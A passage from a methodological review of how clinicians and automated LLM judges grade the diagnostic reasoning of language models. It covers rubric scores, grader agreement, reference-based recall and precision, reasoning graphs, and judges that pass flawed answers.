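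These results show that models write notes that score well on R-IDEA, but they are weaker evidence that the reasons in those notes are true. GPT-4 had the highest R-IDEA scores, but when Cabral and colleagues separately counted incorrect reasoning, they found it in 13.8% of GPT-4's responses, compared with 2.8% of the residents' and 12.5% of the attending physicians'.

A physician who writes "appendicitis, call the surgeons" may have reasoned well but has documented almost none of that reasoning. A model explains its leading diagnosis and two alternatives every time, because writing takes it no effort. A full explanation is a fair sign of careful thought when it comes from a physician, but mostly a sign of fluent writing when it comes from a model.

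R-IDEA also can't reliably distinguish o1-preview from a newer model that reasons better, because o1-preview already gets full marks 97.5% of the time. Researchers who want to compare current models need stricter criteria.

### A rubric that also marks biases

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on R-IDEA, with added questions about errors and harm, to test a system in which several agents play medical specialists. The agents edit the case, for instance by changing "rebound tenderness" to "no rebound tenderness", and measure how much the edit changes the model's confidence in its diagnosis. They then use the results to argue about which findings matter.

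The measure of change is the gap between the probability of the original diagnosis and the probability of the diagnosis the model gives after the edit. This gap alone can mislead, because if the model switches from appendicitis at 0.9 to gastroenteritis at 0.9, the gap is zero even though the diagnosis changed. The system therefore also considers how different the two diagnoses are when it chooses which edits to show the agents.

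Two physicians compared this system with ordinary step-by-step prompting on 12 pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and m1-7b. They answered yes-or-no questions about factual errors, hallucinations, critical harm and completeness, and rated five other qualities from 1 to 5, including logical coherence and usefulness to clinicians. This system had lower error rates than ordinary prompting, but the physicians still reported factual errors in 37.5% of their judgements of it, hallucinations in 16.7% and critical harm in 8.3%. They judged its reasoning complete in 79.2%.

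The physicians could also highlight biases and reasoning errors in the text:

| Label | Multi-agent system | Ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | 4 | 3 |
| Overinvestigation | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect causal attribution | 4 | 7 |

You and colleagues call all three "anchoring-related biases", although none of them requires the model to have held on to a first impression. An incorrect causal attribution is simply an error in reasoning that another physician could check against the case. Omission bias is harder to check, because a missing step may reflect either a preference for inaction or forgetfulness. The totals, 9 and 10, are too close to show that either method is less biased. Highlighting is still good practice because it ties each label to a passage that others can read.

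### Which criteria graders agree on

In *ClinicRealm*, a comparison of language models with conventional machine learning on clinical predictions, five clinicians graded model output. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. If half of the labels were positive, two randomly chosen clinicians would agree 63% of the time at the bottom of this range and about 90% at the top, compared with 50% by chance. A single clinician's score would be close to useless at a kappa of 0.26 and fairly dependable at 0.79.

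Qiao and colleagues give agreement for several kinds of judgement from the same project. Two clinicians independently graded 200 examples of each:

| Judgement | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment plan break a safety rule? | List of rules | 0.88 |
| Did a repeated question produce useful information? | Yes or no | 0.86 |
| Does the reply suit the patient's question? | Yes or no | 0.85 |
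| Did the model deal with the patient's concern? | Yes or no | 0.83 |
| Are the reasons for the diagnosis sound? | Four scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.81 |
| Does the advice help the patient follow the treatment? | Three scores from 0 to 1 | 0.79 |
| Did the model share the decision with the patient? | Three scores from 0 to 1 | 0.77 |

The clinicians agreed most on whether a plan breaks a written rule and least on broad qualities of a conversation. The three graded scales had the lowest agreement, even though it was probably measured more leniently for them. For graded scales, the researchers used a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so the penalty when two clinicians give 0 and 0.5 is a quarter of the penalty when they give 0 and 1.

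Another of their tasks suggests that finer distinctions are part of the reason. Clinicians sorted 1,847 pieces of information by how necessary they were for a diagnosis. Kappa was 0.78 for whether an item was essential and 0.73 when they also had to separate supporting items from optional ones. They often disagreed about how important risk factors were, such as whether a history of smoking is essential for diagnosing pneumonia.

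The agreement of 0.81 on diagnostic reasoning is high for this field and may not carry over to other studies. The rubric lists each case's key positive and negative findings, so the physicians are largely checking the reasons against that list. The figure also combines all four criteria, so agreement on evidence could be much higher than agreement on uncertainty.

Pooled results can be consistent with almost any level of agreement between graders. In the study by You and colleagues, two physicians graded 12 answers from the multi-agent system, which makes 24 judgements per question. They reported factual errors in 9 of the 24 (37.5%). When both physicians find an error in the same answer, they add two to the count, so an odd total means that they disagreed at least once. A total of nine could come from a single disagreement, with a kappa of 0.82, or from nine disagreements, with a kappa as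 low as −0.59. The total for completeness, 19 of 24, is also odd. The totals for hallucination (4) and critical harm (2) are even, so the physicians may have agreed completely, or they may never have flagged the same answer.

Across these studies, graders tend to agree more when they can point to something in the text or in a rule, and less when they must decide how much something matters. The very low agreement in Zwaan's study fits this pattern, since graders have little to point to when judging whether a cognitive bias was present. There are exceptions, such as Jin and colleagues' study of GPT-4V, where physicians agreed more about the model's reasoning than about its reading of images.

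### Hiding the outcome and the model's name

Even with a good rubric, graders can give bad scores if they know too much. The main problem is knowing the correct diagnosis, because physicians judge the same reasoning more harshly after a bad outcome. Yet many studies give graders the answer. Wu and colleagues gave it to their judge, as did Qiao and colleagues, and Jin's physicians had the official explanation beside them.

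Telling graders the correct diagnosis is sensible, because otherwise they may accept a persuasive argument for the wrong disease. But knowing the diagnosis can also bias how they judge the reasoning. Grading in two passes avoids most of this bias. In the first pass, physicians see the patient's record and the model's reasons and mark unsupported findings, false medical facts and steps that don't follow. In the second pass, they learn the correct diagnosis and may mark errors they missed, but they can't change their earlier scores. The difference between the passes would show how much knowing the diagnosis changed their judgement.

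This doesn't hide the outcome completely, since a physician who reads "appendicitis" will often work out that it is right. Mixing correct and incorrect answers helps, because graders can't assume that every answer is correct. Similarly, both methods had reached the correct diagnosis in half of the pairs that You and colleagues used, and both had failed in the other half, so knowing the outcome couldn't favour one method over the other.

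Jiang and colleagues want case authors to finalize the scoring key, including the acceptable alternative answers and the point in the case at which the model must decide, before anyone reads the models' responses. Otherwise, a case author who likes a particular response might decide afterwards that a finding it left out was not essential.

Graders should also not know which model wrote an answer. Wu and colleagues replaced model names with random codes and shuffled the order of the responses. Removing names may not be enough when the answers look different. The physicians in the multi-agent study described the answers from ordinary prompting as verbose and repetitive, so they could probably have learned to recognise them. Both physicians had co-written the paper. They found the new system's reasoning more trustworthy in 66.7% of comparisons, and that of ordinary prompting in 16.7%. A study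 that depends on such judgements should use outside graders, even though they might well have had the same preference.

### First scores, adjudication and consensus

Physicians need to give their first scores alone, because kappa is meaningful only for independent scores. If two physicians discuss an answer before scoring it, their scores will match more often, but the match may only show that one persuaded the other.

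When two graders' scores differ, many studies ask a third person to decide. Qiao and colleagues brought in a senior clinician when the first two clinicians gave opposite yes-or-no labels or differed by "more than one scale point". The scale was 0, 0.5 and 1, so the second condition presumably means that one clinician gave 0 and the other gave 1. Their description of the procedure doesn't cover cases where one gave 0.5 and the other gave 1.

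The final score after adjudication doesn't show whether the graders originally agreed. If two physicians both think an explanation is mediocre and give it 3 out of 5, the consensus is 3. They may also compromise on 3 if one gives it 1 because of the invented temperature and the other gives it 5 because the remaining findings settle the diagnosis. That compromise hides their disagreement about whether an invented finding matters, and neither of them thought 3 was the right score.

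Clinicians working on MedConsultBench disagreed about whether it is essential to ask a patient with suspected pneumonia about smoking. The team labelled disputed items like this one essential if clinical guidelines listed them. That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but the finished key doesn't distinguish disputed items from undisputed ones. A model that never asks about smoking therefore loses credit for omitting a question that a qualified clinician thought it could leave out.

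Studies can easily avoid this loss of information by publishing the first scores alongside the final ones, with the number of answers that needed adjudication. For claimed biases, the first scores may be more interesting than the final ones. If five physicians split three to two on whether a colleague anchored, the split reflects the evidence better than a final verdict of "anchoring present".

### Three ways to combine the grades

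When physicians grade an answer's diagnosis and reasons separately, the safest option is to report both grades, as Jin and colleagues did for GPT-4V. Readers can then decide how much flawed reasons matter to them. But two grades don't produce a ranking when one model is better at diagnosis and another at explaining.

A weighted score produces a ranking by letting strengths offset weaknesses, so the answer with the invented temperature could get 4.4 out of 5. Some errors shouldn't be offset, so Jiang and colleagues add a separate flag for safety-critical errors that a high total can't cancel. They also treat the weighted total as optional and want researchers to choose the weights before seeing results.

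Qiao and colleagues instead cap the overall score at 0.45 for any model that proposes even one treatment plan with a serious safety violation. History taking counts for 55% of the score, diagnosis for 20%, treatment for 15% and follow-up for 10%. Every model they tested proposed some unsafe plans, but the reported overall scores go up to 0.81, so they seem to leave out the cap. Applying the cap as written would have lowered every score above 0.45 to 0.45 and removed the differences between those models.

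The strictest method counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. One evaluation used it for language models that applied QUADAS-2, a checklist for judging whether studies of diagnostic tests are likely to be biased. The models got both the answer and the reasoning right in 72.95% of judgements, and gave a right answer with wrong reasoning in another 2.95%. About 75.9% of the answers were therefore right, and roughly one in 26 of those had wrong reasoning. This low rate is weak evidence about diagnosis, because the models were appraising published studies, not diagnosing patients.

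The same method would make a much bigger difference to GPT-4V's score. Only the 109 correct answers with flawless explanations would count, so its score on Jin's 207 questions would fall from 81.6% to 52.7%. Much of that fall would come from minor flaws. A strict method needs a clear line between flaws that should disqualify an answer and flaws that shouldn't, and the yes-or-no rule for hallucination is probably too severe to serve as that line.

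### How grader error changes the results

The strict method also depends heavily on graders being right about individual answers. Suppose a model gives 100 correct diagnoses, 20 of them with bad reasons. On average, a grader with 70% sensitivity would flag 14 of the 20 bad reasons, and if his specificity is 90%, he would also wrongly flag 8 of the 80 good ones.

| | Bad reasons | Good reasons | Total |
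|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Passed | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

He flags 22 answers, 8 of them wrongly, and misses 6 answers with bad reasons. His total is close to the true total of 20 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Someone who used his flags to remove bad explanations from a teaching collection would throw out 8 good ones and keep 6 bad ones.

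The errors cancel less well at other rates. If $p$ is the true share of bad reasons, this grader will flag a share of

$$0.70p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.60p$$

Suppose a physician flags 70% of bad reasons and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. He would report a rate of 13% for a model with bad reasons in 5% of its answers and 40% for a model with bad reasons in 50%, shrinking a true difference of 45 percentage points to 27. Researchers who know the grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate from the reported one. A reported rate of 22% gives a true rate of (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 20%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong.

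To learn those two figures, researchers need answers whose flaws they already know, including some that the grader passed. Checking only the flags doesn't show what the grader missed. Wu and colleagues report that an expert confirmed 97.22% of their judge's hallucination flags, far better than the 64% in this example, but not how many hallucinations the judge missed.

Another grader with the same abilities, making errors independently, would also be expected to flag 22 of the 100 answers. But the two would disagree on about 23 answers, and their kappa would be about 0.34, within the range for clinicians in ClinicRealm. Two research groups could therefore publish the same rate of bad reasons while disagreeing about which answers contain them.

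If a third grader of equal ability settled those 23 disagreements, the panel would flag about 18 answers, only 2 of them wrongly, and would miss about 4. Adjudication is well worth the effort under these conditions, but the improvement depends on the graders making different mistakes. If all three accept "anchoring" whenever they know a diagnosis was wrong, the first two will agree, the third will have nothing to settle, and the false claims will pass.

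## Comparing the reasons with a reference, step by step

A physician who grades with a rubric has to judge every reason each model gives. Researchers can avoid much of this work by collecting good reasons for each case once, then counting how many of them a model gives. Clinicians supply these reference reasons, either directly or through published case reports. An automated judge usually does the counting, so one benchmark can cover hundreds of cases.

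Counting the words an explanation shares with the reference doesn't work well, because "rebound tenderness" and "no rebound tenderness" share most of their words but support opposite conclusions. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five measures of text similarity on explanations from twelve models, and the measures' correlations with experts' scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. A grader can instead compare the claims in the explanation with those in the reference.

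### Splitting, matching and counting

The grader splits the reference reasoning and the model's reasoning into single claims, decides which claims mean the same thing, and counts the matches. Suppose the reference for the young man with appendicitis contains five reasons:

1. His pain moved from the navel to the lower right abdomen.
2. The tenderness is greatest at McBurney's point.
3. He has rebound tenderness.
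4. Vomiting is common in appendicitis.
5. Gastroenteritis rarely causes tenderness in one spot.

A model also diagnoses appendicitis and gives eight reasons:

| Model's reason | Match in the reference | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The pain moved to the lower right abdomen | 1 | Yes |
| He is most tender at McBurney's point | 2 | Yes |
| Letting go of the abdomen hurts | 3 | Yes |
| Appendicitis often causes vomiting | 4 | Yes |
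| Appendicitis is common at his age | None | Yes |
| The pain got worse over a day, which fits appendicitis | None | Yes |
| His temperature of 38.9 °C points to an inflamed organ | None | No, nobody took his temperature |
| Gastroenteritis does not cause vomiting | None | No, it does |

Recall is the share of the reference reasons that the model gave, and precision is the share of the model's reasons that are in the reference:

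$$\text{recall} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.50$$

F1 combines them in a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.80}{1.30} \approx 0.62$$

The last four rows of the table don't affect recall. A model that gave only the first four reasons, and invented none, would also have a recall of 0.80, but its F1 would be 0.89. Padding can even raise recall. A model that listed forty reasons, including all five in the reference, would have a recall of 1.00 but an F1 of only 0.22.

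Precision counts a sound reason as an error if it isn't in the reference, so the true remark about the man's age lowers precision as much as the invented temperature does. Six of the eight reasons (75%) are sound, but two of those aren't in the reference, so precision is 50%.

The scores also depend on how finely the grader splits the text. Suppose the grader counts tenderness at McBurney's point and rebound tenderness as one reason in the reference but as two in the model's answer. The reference then has four reasons and the model's answer has eight. If each reason can match only once, there are three matches, and F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.50.

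### Benchmarks that measure recall alone

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the reference reasons in *MedCaseReasoning* from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. They started with 98,994 reports, kept those that mention a differential diagnosis, and filtered them for quality. This left 14,489 cases, 897 of which they used for testing. For each case, a language model wrote up what the physicians knew before they formed a differential diagnosis. It also listed the report's reasons for considering or excluding each alternative, with quotations. An automated judge then checked which of these reasons appeared in the tested model's reasoning.

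The researchers deliberately left out precision because a case report may not include every good reason. This avoids penalizing models for sound extra reasons, but it also lets unsound ones go unpenalized. One of their examples shows the problem. A patient who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, developed psychosis. The case report gives a diagnosis of schizophrenia after excluding three other causes. Llama-3.1-8B gave one of the three reasons and the wrong diagnosis. After training on the case reports, it gave all three reasons and the right diagnosis.

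The trained model also made a bad argument in its reasoning but still scored three out of three. It ruled out organ rejection from missed medication because the level of the anti-rejection drug was low. Missed doses would lower that level, so the finding supports the explanation the model ruled out.

A statement that matches the reference can also contain an error. The judge's instructions count "fever due to a viral infection" as a match for "fever", so a model could attribute the young man's rebound tenderness to a kidney stone and still get credit for the rebound tenderness.

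The table shows some of the results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI doesn't release o3's full reasoning, so the researchers couldn't score it.

| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not available | 47.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| m1-7b-23k | 49.5% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
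| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 16.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the case reports | 48.5% | 27.8% | 47.9% |

More accurate models tended to have higher recall, with a correlation of 0.71. But recall also correlated with the length of the reasoning, at 0.79, so some of the higher scores may reflect more writing. The m1-7b-23k model covered about as many reference reasons as the trained Llama model but got far fewer diagnoses right.

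The recall figures are probably somewhat high. If any of a model's ten attempts at a case was correct, the researchers scored the reasoning from a correct attempt. DeepSeek R1's 64.2% therefore doesn't measure the reasoning a user would get from asking once.

Recall also gives every missing reason the same weight. In one case, m1-7b-23k diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, in a patient with adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness. It missed the report's argument that the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever rose. That argument distinguished the two diseases, so leaving it out was much worse than leaving out a minor supporting detail.

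Zhou and colleagues also measured recall, but against reasons that experts wrote for their benchmark, MedThink-Bench. It has 500 questions in ten areas of medicine, including diagnosis. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled disagreements. An automated judge compared each expert step with the model's whole explanation, so the score doesn't depend on how the model's text is split.

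The experts' purpose-written reasons also had the advantage of being new, whereas the questions came from public collections and some models had probably seen them in training. When the researchers looked only at 200 questions that showed no sign of having been seen, some models' accuracy fell noticeably, while the reasoning scores barely changed.

The models ranked very differently on reasoning than on accuracy. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the highest reasoning score, with experts finding 75.9% of the necessary steps in its explanations, but it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%.

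Zhou and colleagues take this gap as evidence that accuracy alone is a poor measure of medical reasoning. They are right that a wrong answer can follow several good steps, but the gap also reveals a weakness in their score. If the reference has five steps, a model that misses only the decisive one still gets 80%, and adding a false claim that leads to the wrong answer does not lower the score. A model that gives most of the expert steps but mostly wrong answers has shown relevant medical knowledge, but not the ability to use it to reach the right conclusion.

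Long reasoning is also harder to grade, because a model may raise an idea and then drop it. In one case, Qwen3-32B raised an idea that matched an expert step and later rejected that idea, but the judge still counted it as correct.

### Checking reasons that are not in the reference

A grader can look up an unmatched reason instead of ignoring it or marking it wrong. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, do this in MedR-Bench, which includes 957 diagnostic cases from reports published after July 2024. An automated judge scores three things:

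- Efficiency is the share of steps that add something towards the answer. Steps that only restate the record, repeat an earlier conclusion or are irrelevant don't count.
- Factuality is the share of those useful steps that are medically correct. The judge searches the web for each step, summarises the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them.
- Completeness is recall, the share of the case report's reasons that the model mentions.

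When models received all the test results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest completeness, 83.3%, and QwQ-32B was close behind at 80.0%, so they would look about equally good on recall alone. However, only 71.2% of QwQ-32B's steps were useful, and 84.0% of those were factual, compared with 98.2% for Gemini. QwQ-32B covered the reference partly by writing a lot.

These scores aren't comparable across benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 diagnosed 89.8% of MedR-Bench cases correctly when it had all the test results, but only 32.0% of MedCaseReasoning cases on a single attempt. The difference probably comes mostly from the cases and how much information the model received.

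In the young man's case, the factuality check should catch the false claim that gastroenteritis doesn't cause vomiting and accept the remark about his age. It would probably miss the invented temperature, because the check Qiu and colleagues describe uses web pages, not the patient's record, and any medical website will confirm that fever can accompany appendicitis. A high factuality score therefore means that the medical claims are mostly right, but the patient's findings could still be invented.

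This limitation matters most when information is missing. Most models had lower factuality scores when they diagnosed patients after a single request for test results than when they had all the information. Qiu and colleagues suggest that missing results make hallucinated reasoning more likely. If so, hallucinations may increase by more than the scores show, because a plausible invented result could pass the check.

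Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, instead count all unmatched claims. They tested two models on 24 internal medicine cases from published reports. The models received the history, examination and routine blood tests first, then the images, and finally the most informative test results. A language model split each answer into claims and was told to keep relevant ones even if they were wrong or unsupported. Another model matched these claims with the report's reasons, using each claim at most once and accepting claims that were broader or less precise than the reasons they matched.

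| Source of the reasoning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reference dialogues | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The figures are averages over the cases, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Claude Haiku 4.5 has higher recall than o4-mini but lower F1, so leaving out precision can reverse a ranking. With only 24 cases, neither difference is strong evidence about which model reasons better.

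The last row is the most useful because it shows the highest precision we can realistically expect in this system, which is closer to 0.67 than to 1.00. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference dialogues from the reasoning in the case reports themselves, so nearly all their claims should have matched, but a third did not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to extra explanatory wording and differences in how finely the claims were split.

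The two models still score far below that ceiling, probably in large part because their diagnoses were often wrong. Their F1 scores for the final diagnosis were only 0.35 and 0.25, and here, as in Bassett and colleagues' study, a model that names the wrong disease can hardly match the reference reasons. The published averages combine right and wrong diagnoses, so they don't show how often a correct diagnosis came with unsupported reasons.

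These faults were hard to notice from how either model wrote. An automated judge rated the coherence of their reasoning at 4.54 and 4.29 out of 5.

### Comparing the structure of the reasoning

A list of claims can lose the connections between them. An explanation might use "he has vomited" as evidence for appendicitis or against another diagnosis, and a grader who matches only the finding won't notice the difference. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) preserves these connections by turning each explanation into a graph, a set of points joined by labelled arrows. For the young man, arrows could run from "rebound tenderness" to "appendicitis", labelled "supports", and to "gastroenteritis", labelled "argues against".

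Patel collected 750 written reasoning traces, one for each combination of five models, 50 cases and three prompts. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the cases came from a series of difficult diagnoses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5.4 drew the graphs. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and judged 98.4% of their arrows correct.

Patel then measured how similar pairs of graphs were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models' graphs had an average similarity of 0.488 when both models diagnosed a case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, and Patel concludes that accuracy and the structure of the reasoning capture different aspects of a model's behaviour.

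The similarity score contains almost no information about what the reasons were, so these numbers can't show that right and wrong diagnoses had equally good reasons. The score is a weighted average of five parts. The table gives each part's similarity for pairs of traces about different patients with similar illnesses, under one of the three prompts. The last column is the part's weight times its similarity.

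| What the score compares | Weight | Average similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of arrows, such as "finding supports diagnosis" | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.306 |
| Diagnoses named | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Findings cited | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Summary terms, such as "acute-onset" | 0.10 | About 0.51 | 0.051 |
| Share of arrows that distinguish two diagnoses | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.098 |

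The total similarity is 0.456, and findings and diagnoses supply about 0.3% of it. Nearly all of the rest comes from the graphs having similar patterns. The contribution from summary terms is also misleading, because about half of the pairs had no such terms in either graph and the score counts two empty lists as identical. When Patel shuffled the labels on the graphs at random, the similarity was 0.466, slightly higher than for real explanations of similar illnesses. Two graphs drawn from the same explanation scored 0.825, so the measure can detect a close match.

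Patel doesn't give this breakdown for the pairs that produced 0.488 and 0.484, in which two models reasoned about the same patient. Those pairs should share more findings, but their scores are barely above the 0.472 average for one model reasoning about two patients with unrelated illnesses. A measure that rises by less than 0.02 when both explanations concern the same patient is of little use for judging whether they give the same reasons.

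Wording explains part of this, because the graphs use the models' own words as labels, so "rebound tenderness" and "pain on release" would count as different findings. When two language models drew graphs of the same explanation, the overlap in content was only 0.125. But matching findings by meaning instead of exact wording only raised the overlap between similar cases from 0.002 to 0.003.

A better similarity score still wouldn't measure whether the reasoning is true, because Patel compared the graphs with each other, not with the patients' records or reference reasoning. An arrow to appendicitis from an invented fever counts the same as one from real rebound tenderness, and two models that both invented the fever would score as more similar. Patel also warns that reasoning isn't reliable just because it looks consistent.

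Graphs may be more useful for inspecting one explanation at a time. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of how medical language models reason, describes graph methods as well suited to causal and counterfactual reasoning. A grader could compare a model's graph with one that clinicians drew for the same case. This would show when a model cites the right finding in support of the wrong diagnosis, which a list of findings would not show.

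### Sound reasons that differ from the reference

The main objection to scoring against a reference is that there is often more than one good argument for a diagnosis. One physician might diagnose the young man's appendicitis from the path of the pain and the rebound tenderness. Another might do so by excluding the other causes of pain in the lower right abdomen. Both could be right, yet few of their reasons would match. *A roadmap for medical large language models*, a 2026 review, makes the broader complaint that comparing outputs with reference texts doesn't adequately show whether a system is clinically valid.

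Case reports are also an imperfect record of how physicians think, because physicians write them after learning the diagnosis. They can leave out wrong turns, and hindsight bias may make some findings seem more important than they did at the time. Reports also rarely explain why physicians ordered each test, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't calculate completeness for the models' choice of tests.

In a sample case from *MedCaseReasoning*, the reference reasons rely on findings the model never received. A 47-year-old woman had a small breast tumour, and a needle biopsy showed an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The case description given to the model ends when she chooses to have the breast removed. The correct answer is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer, and both reference reasons depend on how its cells look or react to a stain under the microscope. The model couldn't honestly give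 those reasons, even if it named the right disease by luck.

Most of the cases are probably better than this one. Four physicians reviewed 100 of them and found that in 92% the diagnosis was faithful to the report and could reasonably be inferred from the information given. Wu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some unsolvable cases remain. They also say recall should be read as agreement with how clinicians reason in published reports, not as a score against a single gold standard.

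Measuring only recall would answer the objection, since it treats the reference as a minimum and doesn't penalize a model for adding to it, but it would also excuse invented findings. Having a physician check the unmatched reasons against both the record and medical sources is better. In the worked example, the physician would check four reasons instead of eight. The result would be a recall of 0.80 and two unsound reasons out of eight, which is much more informative than an F1 of 0.62. A physician should still sample the matched reasons, because a match can hide an error like the one about the kidney stone.

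Reasons that experts wrote for the benchmark avoid the gaps in case reports, but a case can still have several good arguments. Researchers could store more than one acceptable argument for each case and score the model against the one that fits best. The extra work may be worthwhile for cases where physicians are known to take different approaches.

Even an imperfect reference seems better than none. When the judge in Zhou and colleagues' study did not have the expert steps, it gave all twelve models scores between 0.82 and 0.91, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the experts'. With the steps, the two rankings were very similar. The paper is inconsistent about whether the experts counted the steps they thought necessary or the steps already in the reference. If they counted the reference steps, some of this agreement was inevitable.

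The most useful addition would be a score for physicians. Patel lists the lack of a clinician baseline as a limitation, and DeepSeek R1's 64.2% recall, which Wu, Wu and colleagues present as a shortcoming, is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model's score would be unremarkable if physicians who diagnosed the same cases correctly gave only 60% of the published reasons, but poor if they gave 90%.

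Matching against a reference is particularly unsuitable for claims of cognitive bias, because the bias labels overlap and the label in a case report may be unfounded. A reference that listed what the physician found and did would be fairer, because a grader could check a claim of anchoring, for example, against that list.

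## Language models as graders of reasoning

Four medically trained graders spent an estimated 1,000 hours preparing the cases and giving the 5,600 scores in *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026). Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) collected 580,608 scores from four language models in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*. Few research groups could pay physicians for that many scores, so automated judges now do much of the grading, and the results depend on how well they grade.

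### What a judge receives and how researchers check it

For the young man with appendicitis, a judge's prompt might contain the notes from both visits, the tested model's diagnosis and reasons, a rubric, and the known diagnosis. The judge returns a score or label for each criterion, usually in a fixed format that a program can read. The judge can check the reasons only against what the prompt contains.

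To validate a judge, researchers have physicians score some of the same answers and measure how well the two sets of scores match. The result means little unless they also measure how well physicians match each other. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second figure is easy to get wrong. Ten physicians and nine judges marked short answers to 200 exam questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Pairs of physicians agreed at an average kappa of 0.61. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict at 0.69, which makes it seem better than a physician.

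But a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's, because individual errors cancel out. The researchers therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and the average kappa rose to 0.71. By this fairer comparison, the judge agreed with the majority about as well as a typical physician did.

The sample also has to include failures. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a judge and clinicians rated 30 outputs for hallucination and put all of them in the same category, so kappa is undefined. The perfect raw agreement is no evidence that the judge can tell a hallucinated output from a sound one, since the sample didn't contain both.

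### Failed answers that judges passed

Ajmal M. and colleagues tested judges only on failures. They wrote five versions of each of 40 published rare-disease cases. The first was the full report, including the name of the disease. The second left out only the name, and the other three left out more and more of the important clues. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a small medical model), diagnosed every version and wrote out their reasoning.

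Two licensed physicians and two senior interns then scored the answers on seven qualities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Two graders scored each answer, and their agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80. The researchers collected 142 failures, answers that scored 0.25 or lower on at least one quality, and gave them to four judges along with the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis.

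The "hallucination approval rate" is the share of these failures that a judge gave a passing score of 0.75 or higher. Some judges returned a few scores in an unusable format, so the totals differ slightly.

| Judge | Failures scored | Failures passed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
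| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

These are not borderline disagreements. Each approval means that the judge and the human graders were at least half the scale apart.

The name of the measure is misleading, because many of the failures weren't hallucinations. An answer could fail for a wrong diagnosis or for not considering alternatives, and the overall rate depends on how many failures there were of each kind. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the answers with bad reasoning about alternatives. The second figure is the important one for grading reasoning. If 20 of 100 answers had bad reasoning about alternatives, a judge with that pass rate would catch, on average, fewer than one of them. DeepSeek's model did better, passing 33.3% of the answers with bad reasoning about alternatives.

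A low approval rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that failed every answer would approve 0%. Ajmal M. and colleagues don't report how the judges treated a matching set of good answers.

The judges were also small. Three have about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's low-cost model of 2024. Their approval rates may not apply to the much larger models that many researchers now use as judges. Two of the four also graded their own answers. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave its own answers an average of 0.88, compared with 0.79 from the other judges.

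### Clear writing and wrong diagnoses

Ajmal M. and colleagues think the judges responded to fluent writing. Their evidence is the gap between two of the human graders' scores, one for communication and one for the precision of the diagnosis. In the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.881 for communication and 0.453 for diagnosis:

$$0.881 - 0.453 = 0.428$$

Across all versions, the gap was about 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.12 for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, so clear writing was only a modest sign of a correct diagnosis.

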